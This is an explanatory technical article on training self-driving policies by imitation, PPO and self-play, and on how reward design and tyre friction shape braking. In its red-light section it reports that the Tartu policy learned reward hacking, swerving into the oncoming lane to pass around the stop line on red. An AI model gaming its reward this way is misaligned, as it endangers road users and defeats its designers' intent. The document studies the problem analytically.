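Human experts find step 3 awkward because they have to judge how hard to brake in thousands of recorded moments without feeling the car respond. Step 2 puts a half-trained policy in control of the car. A simulator makes both steps easier, since crashes are harmless and the expert can be a program with access to the exact position of every vehicle. *DriveZero* describes one such system, GigaPixel, as using DAgger to train a camera-based policy from a teacher policy that was trained by reinforcement learning.

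*DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a teacher more simply. Its camera-based planner learns from recorded images to copy the path that a teacher trained by reinforcement learning would have driven from that point. The planner trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61 out of 100 on a driving test, slightly below the 93.92 it scored with human paths. The score rose to 94.41 when the teacher also supplied paths to alternative destinations, which a recording cannot provide. The planner never drives during training, so it gets no practice at correcting its own errors.

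### Reinforcement learning step by step

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions and the training program compares the results, so the policy needs no teacher. The main systems in this section use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

PPO trains two networks. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each possible action. The critic, V, estimates the discounted reward the policy will collect from the current situation on. Training repeats three stages.

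In a rollout, the policy drives in many copies of the simulator for a fixed number of steps. It picks each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it sometimes takes an action other than the most probable one. The training program stores each observation, action and reward, along with the probability the policy assigned to the action. In *DriveZero*, one rollout covers 22 seconds in each of 196,608 simulated scenes, or about 21.6 million steps in total.

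**Advantage estimate.** The training program then calculates how much better or worse each action turned out than the critic had expected:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, rₜ is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The term δₜ measures how much better or worse a single step turned out than the critic predicted. The advantage Aₜ adds the δ terms from later steps to δₜ, with less weight the further away they are. With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual discounted reward minus the critic's estimate. This is accurate on average but noisy, because it includes every chance event in the rest of the drive. With λ = 0, the advantage uses the actual reward from only one step and relies on the critic's estimate for the rest. Both Gigaflow and *DriveZero* use λ = 0.95.

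**Clipped update.** The last stage makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. PPO maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Aₜ ) ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and ρₜ is the new probability of the action divided by its probability during the rollout. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − c to 1 + c with the nearest end of that range. Both systems set c to 0.2.

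Suppose the policy braked with probability 0.30 and the advantage was positive. Raising the probability to 0.36 increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage was negative, the gain from lowering the probability stops at 0.24. This limit is useful because the advantages were estimated in situations that the old policy reached, and a policy that changed a lot in one update would reach different situations, where those estimates might be wrong.

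The program also trains the critic to predict the rewards more accurately and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. It trains on the same data three or four times, then discards it and starts a new rollout.

### The reward for one braking manoeuvre

The Tartu reward, with the weights Sisask and colleagues use for testing, shows how these calculations affect braking. As before, a waypoint adds 0.25 and each step above 3 m/s² subtracts 0.01, while a collision at speed v subtracts 1 + 0.1v. Three other terms, for lane position, heading and movement, each add less than 0.0003 per step and make little difference here.

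Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s and a stationary vehicle is 16 m ahead. The vehicle later moves off, so a car that has stopped safely reaches its next waypoint eight seconds after the start. With γ = 0.99, three ways of driving give these discounted rewards:

| What the car does | Comfort | Collision | Waypoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once at 2.67 m/s² and stops after 12 m | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
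| Holds its speed for 0.8 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 14.4 m | −0.17 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Holds its speed and hits the vehicle after 2 s | 0 | −1.47 | 0 | −1.47 |

If the critic's value estimate at the start was −0.20, the advantages with λ = 1 are 0.31, 0.14 and −1.27. PPO therefore makes immediate braking more likely.

The effect on holding speed is less obvious because both the late-braking drive and the crash begin with it. Early in training, perhaps half the drives that begin this way end in a crash. The average advantage of holding speed is then about −0.56, so PPO makes it less likely. Once the policy reliably brakes in time, crashes disappear from the data, and only the comfort penalty of 0.17 still favours braking early. Without that penalty, both safe drives would earn the same reward, so training would not make the gentler one more likely.

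### Choosing the reward

A reward can also encourage unwanted behaviour. Some self-play simulators reward a vehicle for reaching its goal and then remove it from the scene. In *SPACER*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) point out that this encourages vehicles to accelerate unnaturally towards their goals, and that the scene becomes easier as it empties.

Discounting can also encourage a policy to run long red lights, because it might earn more reward that way than by waiting. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training so that drivers with a high red-light penalty would always earn more reward by waiting. They report that the policy also waited at much longer lights in tests.

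How a reward combines its parts also affects what the policy learns. At each step, *DriveZero* scores six aspects of driving from 0 to 1, including comfort, speeding and time to collision, and multiplies the scores together. A car that scores 1 on five aspects and 0 on the sixth earns nothing from this term. If the scores were averaged, it would still earn five-sixths of the maximum and could make up for dangerous driving by being comfortable. The reward penalizes collisions and leaving the road separately.

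### Gigaflow

Gigaflow, Apple's simulator, trains all the moving road users in a scene by self-play. It runs 38,400 scenes at once, each with up to 150 road users, on eight artificial CARLA maps that it stretches, skews and mirrors to make 128 variants. Each road user starts in a random place and receives a random destination, with up to three waypoints. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not script any merges or difficult turns, which arise because many vehicles with different destinations share a small road network.

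All the road users share one policy network with about 3 million parameters, but they drive differently because the simulator gives each one its own reward weights at the start of each episode. The weight on collisions, for example, varies from 0 to 3, so some drivers put avoiding crashes above almost everything else while others give it little or no priority. The policy receives the weights of the vehicle it is driving as an input but cannot observe anyone else's, so it has to cope with reckless drivers without knowing in advance which ones they are. After training, an engineer can make the same network drive cautiously by entering high weights for safety.

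The simulator also makes some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The training program ignores these drivers' actions, but the others have to learn to avoid them.

Pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic because they are modeled as small vehicles that obey the same equations of motion as cars. *SHRED* (2026) describes a newer self-play system that gives each type of road user its own equations of motion, rewards and way of choosing goals.

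As the policy improves, most of its driving becomes routine, and the critic predicts it so well that the advantages are close to zero. The policy learns almost nothing from those steps. Gigaflow discards every step whose absolute advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest recent values. This advantage filtering removes about 80% of the data and raises the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. In a smaller experiment, it also produced a better policy. Without filtering, the policy scored substantially lower on one set of CARLA routes and ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

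The full run of 1.6 billion km took about a trillion steps and less than ten days on eight GPUs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run. Some skills appeared only late in training. In one test, a blocked motorway forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. The policy crashed after 100 million steps of training, merged unreliably after 10 billion and succeeded every time after 100 billion. It needed the full trillion steps to handle a harder test, in which three streams of traffic merged without traffic lights.

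Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without any further training:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 94.3 |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real traffic, so these results show that a policy can handle real road layouts after training only on artificial ones. They are weaker evidence that it can handle human drivers, because the intelligent driver model controls most of the other vehicles in both tests. In the CARLA test, the policy receives the exact positions of other road users, as the best earlier system did. Waymax has no overall score of its own, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised a formula for one.

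The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team reviewed the collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. The team attributed the rest to the simulated drivers or to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping. This suggests that the benchmark leaves little room for improvement, although the team was judging its own system.

In the best-known Gigaflow result, vehicles drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. This test was considerably easier than training. The team removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, reduced traffic to 50 vehicles per scene and gave every driver weights that favoured safety. The policy also made decisions about 15 times per second instead of about three, and it treated its own vehicle as slightly larger than it was, which left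 a margin around it.

Every other driver was also a careful copy of the same policy, so the result shows that the copies are extremely good at avoiding one another, but not how often the policy would crash among people. The paper's reference figure for US drivers, about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, comes from real roads, with bad weather, imperfect visibility and other human drivers.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and they write that developers will need methods for transferring such policies to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about how well the policies work there. They also left out most of the perception system, so the policy received object positions directly instead of inferring them from sensors.

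### Training for the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues, who hope to run their policy on a real car, followed the Gigaflow approach on a map with 436 km of lanes in Tartu. They trained two networks, each on one GPU for eight to ten days. One used a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the other used a simpler design called Deep Sets.

Both did much worse than Gigaflow on CARLA, where the driving score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for infractions:

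| CARLA routes | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |

The Tartu Transformer lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to finish routes. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. The two Tartu policies left the planned route in 45% of the scenarios and got stuck in 17%, for instance when they met an oncoming car while overtaking and neither gave way.

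Gigaflow also had some advantages in the comparison. It had trained on variants of CARLA's own maps, which the Tartu policies had never seen. It had about ten times as many parameters and trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57 for the Transformer and 630 for Deep Sets. The study therefore shows how hard it is to get similar results with fewer resources, but it cannot show which difference mattered most.

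Sisask and colleagues also changed the simulator's physics, because in early experiments their simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road. They gave each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3, so a car that enters a bend too fast now runs wide. Even the lowest coefficient allows harder braking than the policy's maximum of 4 m/s², so in practice the limit affects cornering but not straight-line stops.

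Each vehicle also has a random steering gain and acceleration gain between 0.9 and 1.1. If the policy requests 2.67 m/s² and the gain is 0.9, the car accelerates at only 2.4 m/s². Gigaflow varies its vehicles in a similar way but includes the gains in the policy's input. In the Tartu simulator, the policy cannot observe the gains or friction. Policies trained without these hidden gains steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond in a more complicated way, and made no meaningful progress.

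#### Running red lights through the oncoming lane

The Transformer committed many red-light violations in CARLA, and Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of them. They attribute about 84% to a mismatch between the training reward and CARLA's rules. Their training simulator penalises a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light changes, which the policy had never been penalised for in training.

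The other 16% were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line covers only the lanes that enter the junction. The policy learned to move into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and continue through the red light without a penalty. This is more dangerous than waiting at the light, but it earns more reward.

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction on red, whichever lane the car uses. This would probably close the loophole, but it would not rule out others. They were surprised that Gigaflow ran so few red lights, since its reward for traffic lights appears to be very similar.

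A test score can also omit some driving errors. *DriveZero* reports that adding a penalty for red-light violations reduced the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%. The penalty also lowered the policy's scores on all six nuPlan tests by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan rewards progress but does not check for red-light violations. A developer who chose between the policies only by their nuPlan scores would have picked the one that ran more red lights. The main version of the Xiaomi policy has no red-light term in its reward.

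### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play can also teach a policy conventions that human drivers may not follow, and better penalties do not always solve this. Suppose two cars approach a gap wide enough for only one. If both go, they crash, and if both wait, neither makes progress. Letting the car on the left go first works, and so does letting the car on the right go first. Because both drivers are copies of the same policy, they can settle on either rule and earn the same reward. But a human driver who follows the other rule may enter the gap at the same time as the policy's car.

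More training among copies of the policy may not fix this, since its rule already works with them. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* notes that researchers have found the same problem in the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. It adds that a policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

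The Tartu policy gives a milder example. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. Copies of the policy drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so the copies had evidently found some other way to decide who went first. If the policy's car gave way to a person on the side road, that person might only be puzzled, but a person on the main road would expect the policy's car to wait.

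The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. In these tests, pedestrians followed fixed paths. The policy stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases and behind them in 71%. Its reward had no specific term for giving way to pedestrians.

Gigaflow reduces such problems with nine reward terms and a wide variety of drivers. But writing a rule for every convention is difficult. Sisask and colleagues, for example, say they have not found a general way to determine whether a car has given way correctly at a line. The policy can instead learn conventions from human driving.

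### Adding human driving to self-play

Chang and colleagues use a large model trained on recorded traffic as a reference. Their policy learns by self-play, but it also receives a reward for actions that the reference model considers likely for a human driver:

r = r_task + α log π_ref(a | s)

Here r_task is the reward for driving safely to a goal, π_ref(a | s) is the probability that the reference model gives to action a in state s, and α sets the strength of the human-likeness term. The logarithm of π_ref(a | s) is −1.6 for an action with a probability of 0.2 and −6.9 for a very unusual action with a probability of 0.001.

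The training objective also subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

The divergence is zero if the policy gives each action the same probability as the reference model does. It becomes large if the policy often chooses actions to which the reference model gives a low probability. Self-play constantly produces situations that no human driver in the data encountered, and the reference model, unlike a recording, can give probabilities for those situations too.

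On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, the method raised the overall realism score from 0.710 for ordinary self-play to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the reference model. The simulated vehicles also stayed closer to the recorded paths, with an average distance of 4.1 m instead of 12.7 m. The policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates about nine times as many scenes per second as the reference model. However, the method still depends on a model trained on a large set of human recordings.

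*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, from researchers at New York University and elsewhere, tests how little human driving data is enough. The team first trains a small policy to imitate human driving, using, for example, 30 minutes of data. It then freezes that policy and trains a new one by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the frozen one. Apart from this penalty, the reward consists only of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

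This method also uses the KL divergence, but in the opposite direction, D(τ ‖ π), where τ is the frozen policy and π is the new one. The penalty is largest when the new policy gives almost no probability to an action that a human driver would probably take. Chang's version mainly discourages actions that people rarely take. With either penalty, the policy can depart from human behaviour if the reward for doing so is high enough.

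Training covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The team tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers. In the table below, the score is the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road:

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
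| Self-play, none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| Self-play, 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.976 |
| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.654 |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play reduced at-fault collisions by two-thirds. Thirty minutes is far too little data for imitation alone, which had an at-fault collision rate of 12.5%. In self-play, the policy practices recovering from mistakes, so it needs the human data only to learn which of the many workable ways of driving people prefer.

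The improvement was uneven. Ten minutes of data made the policy's overall score worse. Thirty minutes hardly changed the score, and the policy left the road more than twice as often as it did with no data. The replayed drivers also could not react to the policy, so the test shows whether the policy fits in with what people did on one occasion, not whether it could negotiate with them.

The two methods are hard to rank because Chang and colleagues mainly measure how realistic the simulated traffic is, while the newer study emphasises collisions with replayed drivers. The newer method is more practical for a team with little data. It also controls every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian during training, whereas Chang's main experiment replays the recorded paths of cyclists and pedestrians. This makes it easier to attribute the improvement to the half-hour of human driving.

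### Whether the other drivers need to learn

The main policy in *DriveZero* learns by controlling one car among vehicles that are either replayed from recordings or driven by rules, without self-play. A few vehicles ahead brake suddenly, at up to 10 m/s², because emergency stops are rare in recordings. The policy starts with random parameters and never copies a human driver. The recordings supply only the starting positions, the goals and some of the surrounding traffic.

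For comparison, the Xiaomi team trained self-play versions in which the same policy also controlled up to ten other vehicles. The single-car policy averaged 93.01 over the six nuPlan tests. The best self-play version averaged 93.11, and three others scored between 92.24 and 92.40. The team concludes that self-play works but has no consistent advantage.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates but with a quarter as many simulated scenes at a time. More importantly, nuPlan's other vehicles either replay recordings or follow the intelligent driver model, as did the traffic in the single-car policy's training. A policy that had learned to negotiate with responsive drivers would have little chance to use that skill. The result is good evidence that self-play is unnecessary for a high nuPlan score, but it provides little evidence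 about driving among people.

The Xiaomi team seems to think self-play helps there. It chose self-play for the version it runs on a small fleet of real cars, arguing that vehicles controlled by the policy respond more naturally than replayed or rule-based ones. The team has not published a comparison of the two versions in real traffic.

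## Learning to brake on wet roads

A car's brakes slow its wheels, but friction between the tyres and the road slows the car. The largest friction force is the friction coefficient μ times the load on the tyres. On a level road a heavier car presses down harder but also needs more force to stop, so its mass cancels out, and the highest possible deceleration is μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². The distance a car needs to stop is

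s = vt + v²/(2a), with a ≤ μg

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a delay of half a second adds 6.9 m:

| Braking from 50 km/h | Braking distance | With a 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible, μ = 0.8 | 12.3 m | 19.2 m |
| As hard as possible, μ = 0.4 | 24.6 m | 31.5 m |
| Gently, at 3 m/s² | 32.2 m | 39.1 m |

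Gentle braking takes the same distance on both surfaces because both have enough grip for 3 m/s². It is also the longest of the three stops, so it is safe only if the car starts braking earlier or from a lower speed. If the car is 24.6 m from an obstacle on the slippery road, braking as hard as possible just avoids a collision, while braking at 3 m/s² leads to an impact at 24 km/h. To stop gently within 24.6 m, the car would have to start braking at 44 km/h or less.

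### Slip, locked wheels and anti-lock brakes

A tyre produces a braking force only when it turns slightly more slowly than the road passes beneath it. Engineers measure the difference as slip:

λ = 1 − rω/v

where r is the wheel's radius and ω its rate of rotation. A freely rolling wheel has a slip of 0, and a locked wheel, which slides without turning, has a slip of 1.

Grip depends on slip. Crocetti, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control*, use a standard formula for this relationship, the Burckhardt model:

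μ(λ) = β₁(1 − e^(−β₂λ)) − β₃λ

The three β values describe the surface. Grip rises steeply at first, reaches a peak and then declines. Their values for three surfaces give these results:

| Surface | Peak grip | Slip at the peak | Grip with locked wheels | Braking distance from 50 km/h, peak / locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 1.17 | 17% | 0.76 | 8.4 m / 12.9 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.80 | 13% | 0.51 | 12.3 m / 19.3 m |
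| Snow | 0.19 | 6% | 0.13 | 52 m / 76 m |

A braked wheel's speed is stable while its slip is below the level at which friction peaks. If the brake slows the wheel a little more, slip and friction both increase, and the wheel settles at a new speed. Beyond the peak, more slip reduces friction, so the same brake torque slows the wheel further and it soon locks. Locked front wheels also stop the driver from steering, because friction on a sliding tyre acts against the direction of the slide, whichever way the wheel points.

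Anti-lock brakes keep wheels from locking. They monitor the speed of each wheel, release some brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock, and restore it when the wheel speeds up again. The driver can press the pedal as hard as possible and still steer. The controller that Crocetti and colleagues simulate similarly reduces the requested brake torque until the slip matches a target. A small neural network sets the target from the last 50 measurements of slip and friction. Snow is harder for the network than a uniformly dry or wet road, because friction on snow peaks at a very low slip, where the friction curves for all three surfaces look much alike.

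### Water on the road

A thin film of water reduces grip. If the film is thicker, the tyre cannot push the water aside in time, especially at high speed, so water pressure lifts part of the tyre off the road. If the water lifts the tyre completely, the car is hydroplaning and can hardly brake or steer.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneFactory*, built these effects into a driving simulator. Their friction model treats the tyre's surface as a set of tiny bristles that bend as the tyre slides. In its steady state the formula is

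μ = max(θY_R − Y_F, 0) · θY_R σ₀z

Here θ describes the texture of the road, Y_R is the share of the tyre's contact length that still touches it, and Y_F measures how much of the load the water carries. The last two symbols are the stiffness of the bristles, σ₀, and how far they bend on average, z. As the water gets deeper, Y_R falls and Y_F rises until the first factor reaches zero, which represents full hydroplaning. For ordinary asphalt at 50 km/h, the model gives:

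| Water depth | μ | Shortest braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1.105 | 8.9 m |
| 0.3 mm | 0.959 | 10.3 m |
| 0.5 mm | 0.859 | 11.4 m |
| 1 mm or more | 0.001 | 9.8 km |

Zhu and colleagues set a minimum of 0.001 to avoid zero friction. Friction drops very abruptly between 0.5 and 1 mm, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their friction module against measured braking.

"Wet" can therefore mean very different things in different simulators. The shortest stop from 50 km/h is 11.4 m with 0.5 mm of water in SceneFactory and 12.3 m on Crocetti's wet asphalt. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses μ = 0.4 for wet roads, which gives 24.6 m. Training with μ = 0.4 gives a policy a much stronger incentive to brake early.

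### How reward and friction shape braking

Suppose a policy approaching a stationary car at 50 km/h can either start braking 35 m away at 3 m/s² or wait until the gap is 18 m and brake at 6 m/s². With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, both work, since the first stop takes 32.2 m and the second 16.1 m. The reward that Sisask and colleagues use for testing in Tartu deducts about 0.23 for discomfort from the late stop and nothing from the early one.

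With μ = 0.4, the early stop is unchanged. When the car brakes late, the tyres can provide only 3.9 m/s² of deceleration, so the car hits the obstacle at 26 km/h and receives a collision penalty of about 1.7. Late braking now has a strongly negative advantage, so PPO makes it less likely. If the policy's observation includes the state of the road, the policy can learn to brake earlier when the road is slippery.

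The kinematic bicycle model has no friction limit, so a car that brakes late would still stop in time in any weather. A policy trained with this model would not learn to brake earlier on wet roads.

A policy needs both friction and the comfort penalty to learn to brake early and gently on a slippery road. Without the comfort penalty, it can learn to start early on a wet road but still brake as hard as the tyres allow. With the comfort penalty alone, it can learn to brake gently everywhere but start too late on snow.

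The exact form of the comfort term also matters. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that chooses either no braking or one of four levels of brake pressure. Its reward penalises collisions, short following distances and abrupt changes in pressure. The last penalty applies to stamping on the brake but not to holding it at full pressure afterwards. A separate bonus for smooth braking may discourage holding full pressure, depending on how the simulator defines "smooth".

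### Known, inferred and worst-case grip

A real car cannot directly measure μ, the coefficient of friction between its tires and the road, before it brakes. A developer can give the driving policy an estimate of the road condition, let it infer the grip from how the car responds, or train it to be safe on the most slippery road the car is likely to encounter.

Suppose a bend limits the view ahead to 30 m and the brakes take half a second to act. To be able to stop within that distance, a car can travel at most at 65 km/h if the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, 49 km/h if it is 0.4 and 36 km/h if it is 0.2. A policy that is given the road condition can adjust its speed accordingly, while one that always drives for the worst case has to take the bend at 36 km/h even when the road is dry.

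A policy that infers grip could in principle avoid this drawback, but gentle braking gives it little evidence. If it requests a deceleration of 3 m/s², the car slows at that rate whether μ is 0.4 or 0.8. The deceleration differs clearly only when the policy requests more than 3.9 m/s², and by then the car may be too close to stop. Wheel slip could provide an earlier clue, but the slip curves are nearly identical during gentle braking, which is the same difficulty that Crocetti's network has on snow. Inference is therefore most useful when the car has already braked or accelerated hard on the same surface and the policy has a memory of what happened.

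*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) replaces GPUDrive's vehicle equations with a neural network that has learned how a vehicle moves. The training program can switch the road surface during a drive. It can also include the surface in the policy's observation, which produces what the paper calls an "oracle" policy. The oracle is a useful comparison because it shows how well a policy could drive if it always knew the surface.

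Another common method is to vary friction at random and hide it from the policy. The Tartu simulator does this, but over a range too high to affect straight-line braking. The method is a form of domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's properties during training. It optimises the average reward rather than the worst case, but crash penalties can make the resulting policy similar to one trained for the worst case. In the example above, stopping late on the slippery road reduces the reward by about 1.7. If braking early reduces it by 0.02 through lost time, braking early improves the average once a little over 1% of the training roads are slippery.

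*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compares policies trained with different amounts of friction randomisation, running each for 20 laps in simulation. Policies trained with more randomisation tended to be more cautious, with slower laps but smaller excursions off the track.

Tests on physical machines are scarcer and less direct. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports an experiment with a walking robot on a slippery floor. A policy trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 fell in three of ten trials, while one trained with values from 0.6 to 1.0 never fell. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because if the two policies were equally stable, all three falls would still happen to the first one about one time in ten.

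*High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (2024) describes tests of a real car on a surface with a peak friction coefficient of about 0.8 to 0.9. The team could not change the surface, so it changed the friction used in training. When the simulated friction differed too much from the real friction, the car had trouble completing controlled drifts. Drifting uses all the available grip, so it is more sensitive to this mismatch than an ordinary stop.

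### Training with forces in SceneFactory

SceneFactory gives the policy an estimate of the road condition, including water depth and surface type, along with observations of nearby vehicles and road lines. The simulator takes its road layouts from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and calculates the forces on each vehicle with PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine. It can simulate 256 scenes with 16 vehicles each on one GPU, at 19,250 vehicle steps per second. At that rate, a training run of 314 million steps takes about four and a half hours.

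The simulated car has a rigid body, suspension at each corner and separate brake torques for the front and rear wheels. Zhu and colleagues set 20 of its properties by system identification, which means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements of the vehicle it should reproduce. Their reference was NVIDIA's own, more detailed vehicle model rather than a real car, so the result can be only as realistic as that model. That model performed 139 scripted manoeuvres, including braking, steering and a drive across dry asphalt, wet asphalt and gravel. A search program then tried sets of parameters, kept the quarter that matched best, and sampled new sets near them.

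To find out how much the physics matters, the team trained one policy with these forces and another with a kinematic bicycle model, then tested both policies in both versions of the simulator. The tests used 624 cars in 64 new scenes:

| Trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Bicycle model | PhysX | 47.3% | 14.7% |
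| PhysX | PhysX | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| PhysX | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% |

The policy trained on the bicycle model failed more than half the time once its car had suspension and could slide sideways. The last row shows a much higher success rate, which the paper presents as evidence that a policy trained with richer physics also works with simpler physics. But cars in these tests continued after collisions, so they could hit another vehicle and still count as successful, and nearly half the cars in that row hit something. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the policy steering too much to compensate for forces that the bicycle model lacks. The experiment shows that a policy can depend heavily on its simulator's physics, whether it moves to richer or simpler physics, but it cannot show which version is closer to a real car.

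### Whether the policy learned gentler braking

In the wet-road experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared a friction-aware policy with a friction-blind one. The first trained with wet roads in 10% of its scenes, while the second trained only on dry asphalt. The team tested both on dry asphalt, on asphalt with 0.5 mm of water, and in "hard rain", with 2 mm of water on a slightly coarser surface:

| Road | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Mean peak DRAC (m/s²) |
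|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Friction-aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 |
| Dry | Friction-blind | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 |
| Moderately wet | Friction-aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 |
| Moderately wet | Friction-blind | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 |
| Hard rain | Friction-aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| Hard rain | Friction-blind | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) equals v_r²/(2d), where v_r is the speed at which two vehicles approach each other and d is the gap between them. The table gives the average of each car's highest DRAC during a drive. On the moderately wet road, the friction-aware policy's average was less than half the other policy's, which Zhu and colleagues say is consistent with gentler braking.

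The numbers don't fully support that interpretation. DRAC measures how hard a car would have to brake at a given moment to avoid a collision, not how hard it actually brakes. With μ = 0.86, tyres can deliver at most about 8.4 m/s², so at a DRAC of 27.8 or 58.7 m/s², braking alone could no longer prevent a collision. If two cars are closing at 5 m/s, these values correspond to gaps of only 45 cm and 21 cm.

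Gentler braking would increase DRAC if the car started braking at the same point, because it would still be moving quickly when the gap became small. A lower value suggests that the car slowed earlier or kept further away. DRAC can also fall for reasons unrelated to skill. In hard rain, both policies had a DRAC below 1 because the cars had almost no grip and could barely get moving.

A few extreme values can also distort the average DRAC, since DRAC grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. The difference of 30.9 between the two policies could come from just six of the 624 cars, if each car's peak were about 3,200 m/s² higher with the friction-blind policy. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that requires a gap of 4 mm, which is plausible just before a collision. Medians or the number of cars above a fixed threshold would help rule this out, but the paper reports only means.

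The friction-aware policy also had a 26% lower DRAC on dry asphalt, although Zhu and colleagues report no difference there. The gap widened on the wet road, which is some evidence that the policy responded to water. But they report no repeated training runs, and two runs with identical settings can produce policies that drive differently. They themselves attribute a difference of about two percentage points in goal success to normal variation between saved versions of the policy.

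The simulated brakes are also too weak to use all the grip on the moderately wet road. With a typical wheel radius of 0.33 m, the published torques give a maximum deceleration of between 6 and 7 m/s², while the road allows about 8.4 m/s². In a straight line, the car should therefore stop in roughly the same distance as on dry asphalt. The lower grip would matter mainly in bends or when braking and steering together. A policy trained in this simulator gains little by braking earlier for 0.5 mm of water.

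It is also unclear how much friction varied during training. According to one appendix, the ground had the same friction in every scene, and the policy learned about differences only through its observation. According to another, each vehicle's tyres had their own coefficient. If the first account is right, the wet-road signal was meaningless during training. The collapse in hard rain shows that friction did change during testing.

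Even on the second account, grip was the same everywhere within a scene, so the policy was never trained on puddles or changes of surface. The simulator also calculates grip only once, for a speed of 50 km/h. Slowing down therefore doesn't help a hydroplaning car regain grip in the simulator, although it would on a real road.

The reward has ten terms, none of which penalises harsh braking or otherwise directly encourages gentle braking. They include 45 points for reaching the goal, a 6-point penalty for a collision, and a small penalty when another vehicle is only a few seconds from impact, which encourages slowing down early. A car moving at less than 1 m/s loses 0.05 points per step, so four seconds of waiting loses as many points as the collision penalty. During training, however, a collision also ends the drive, so the car can no longer earn the points for reaching the goal.

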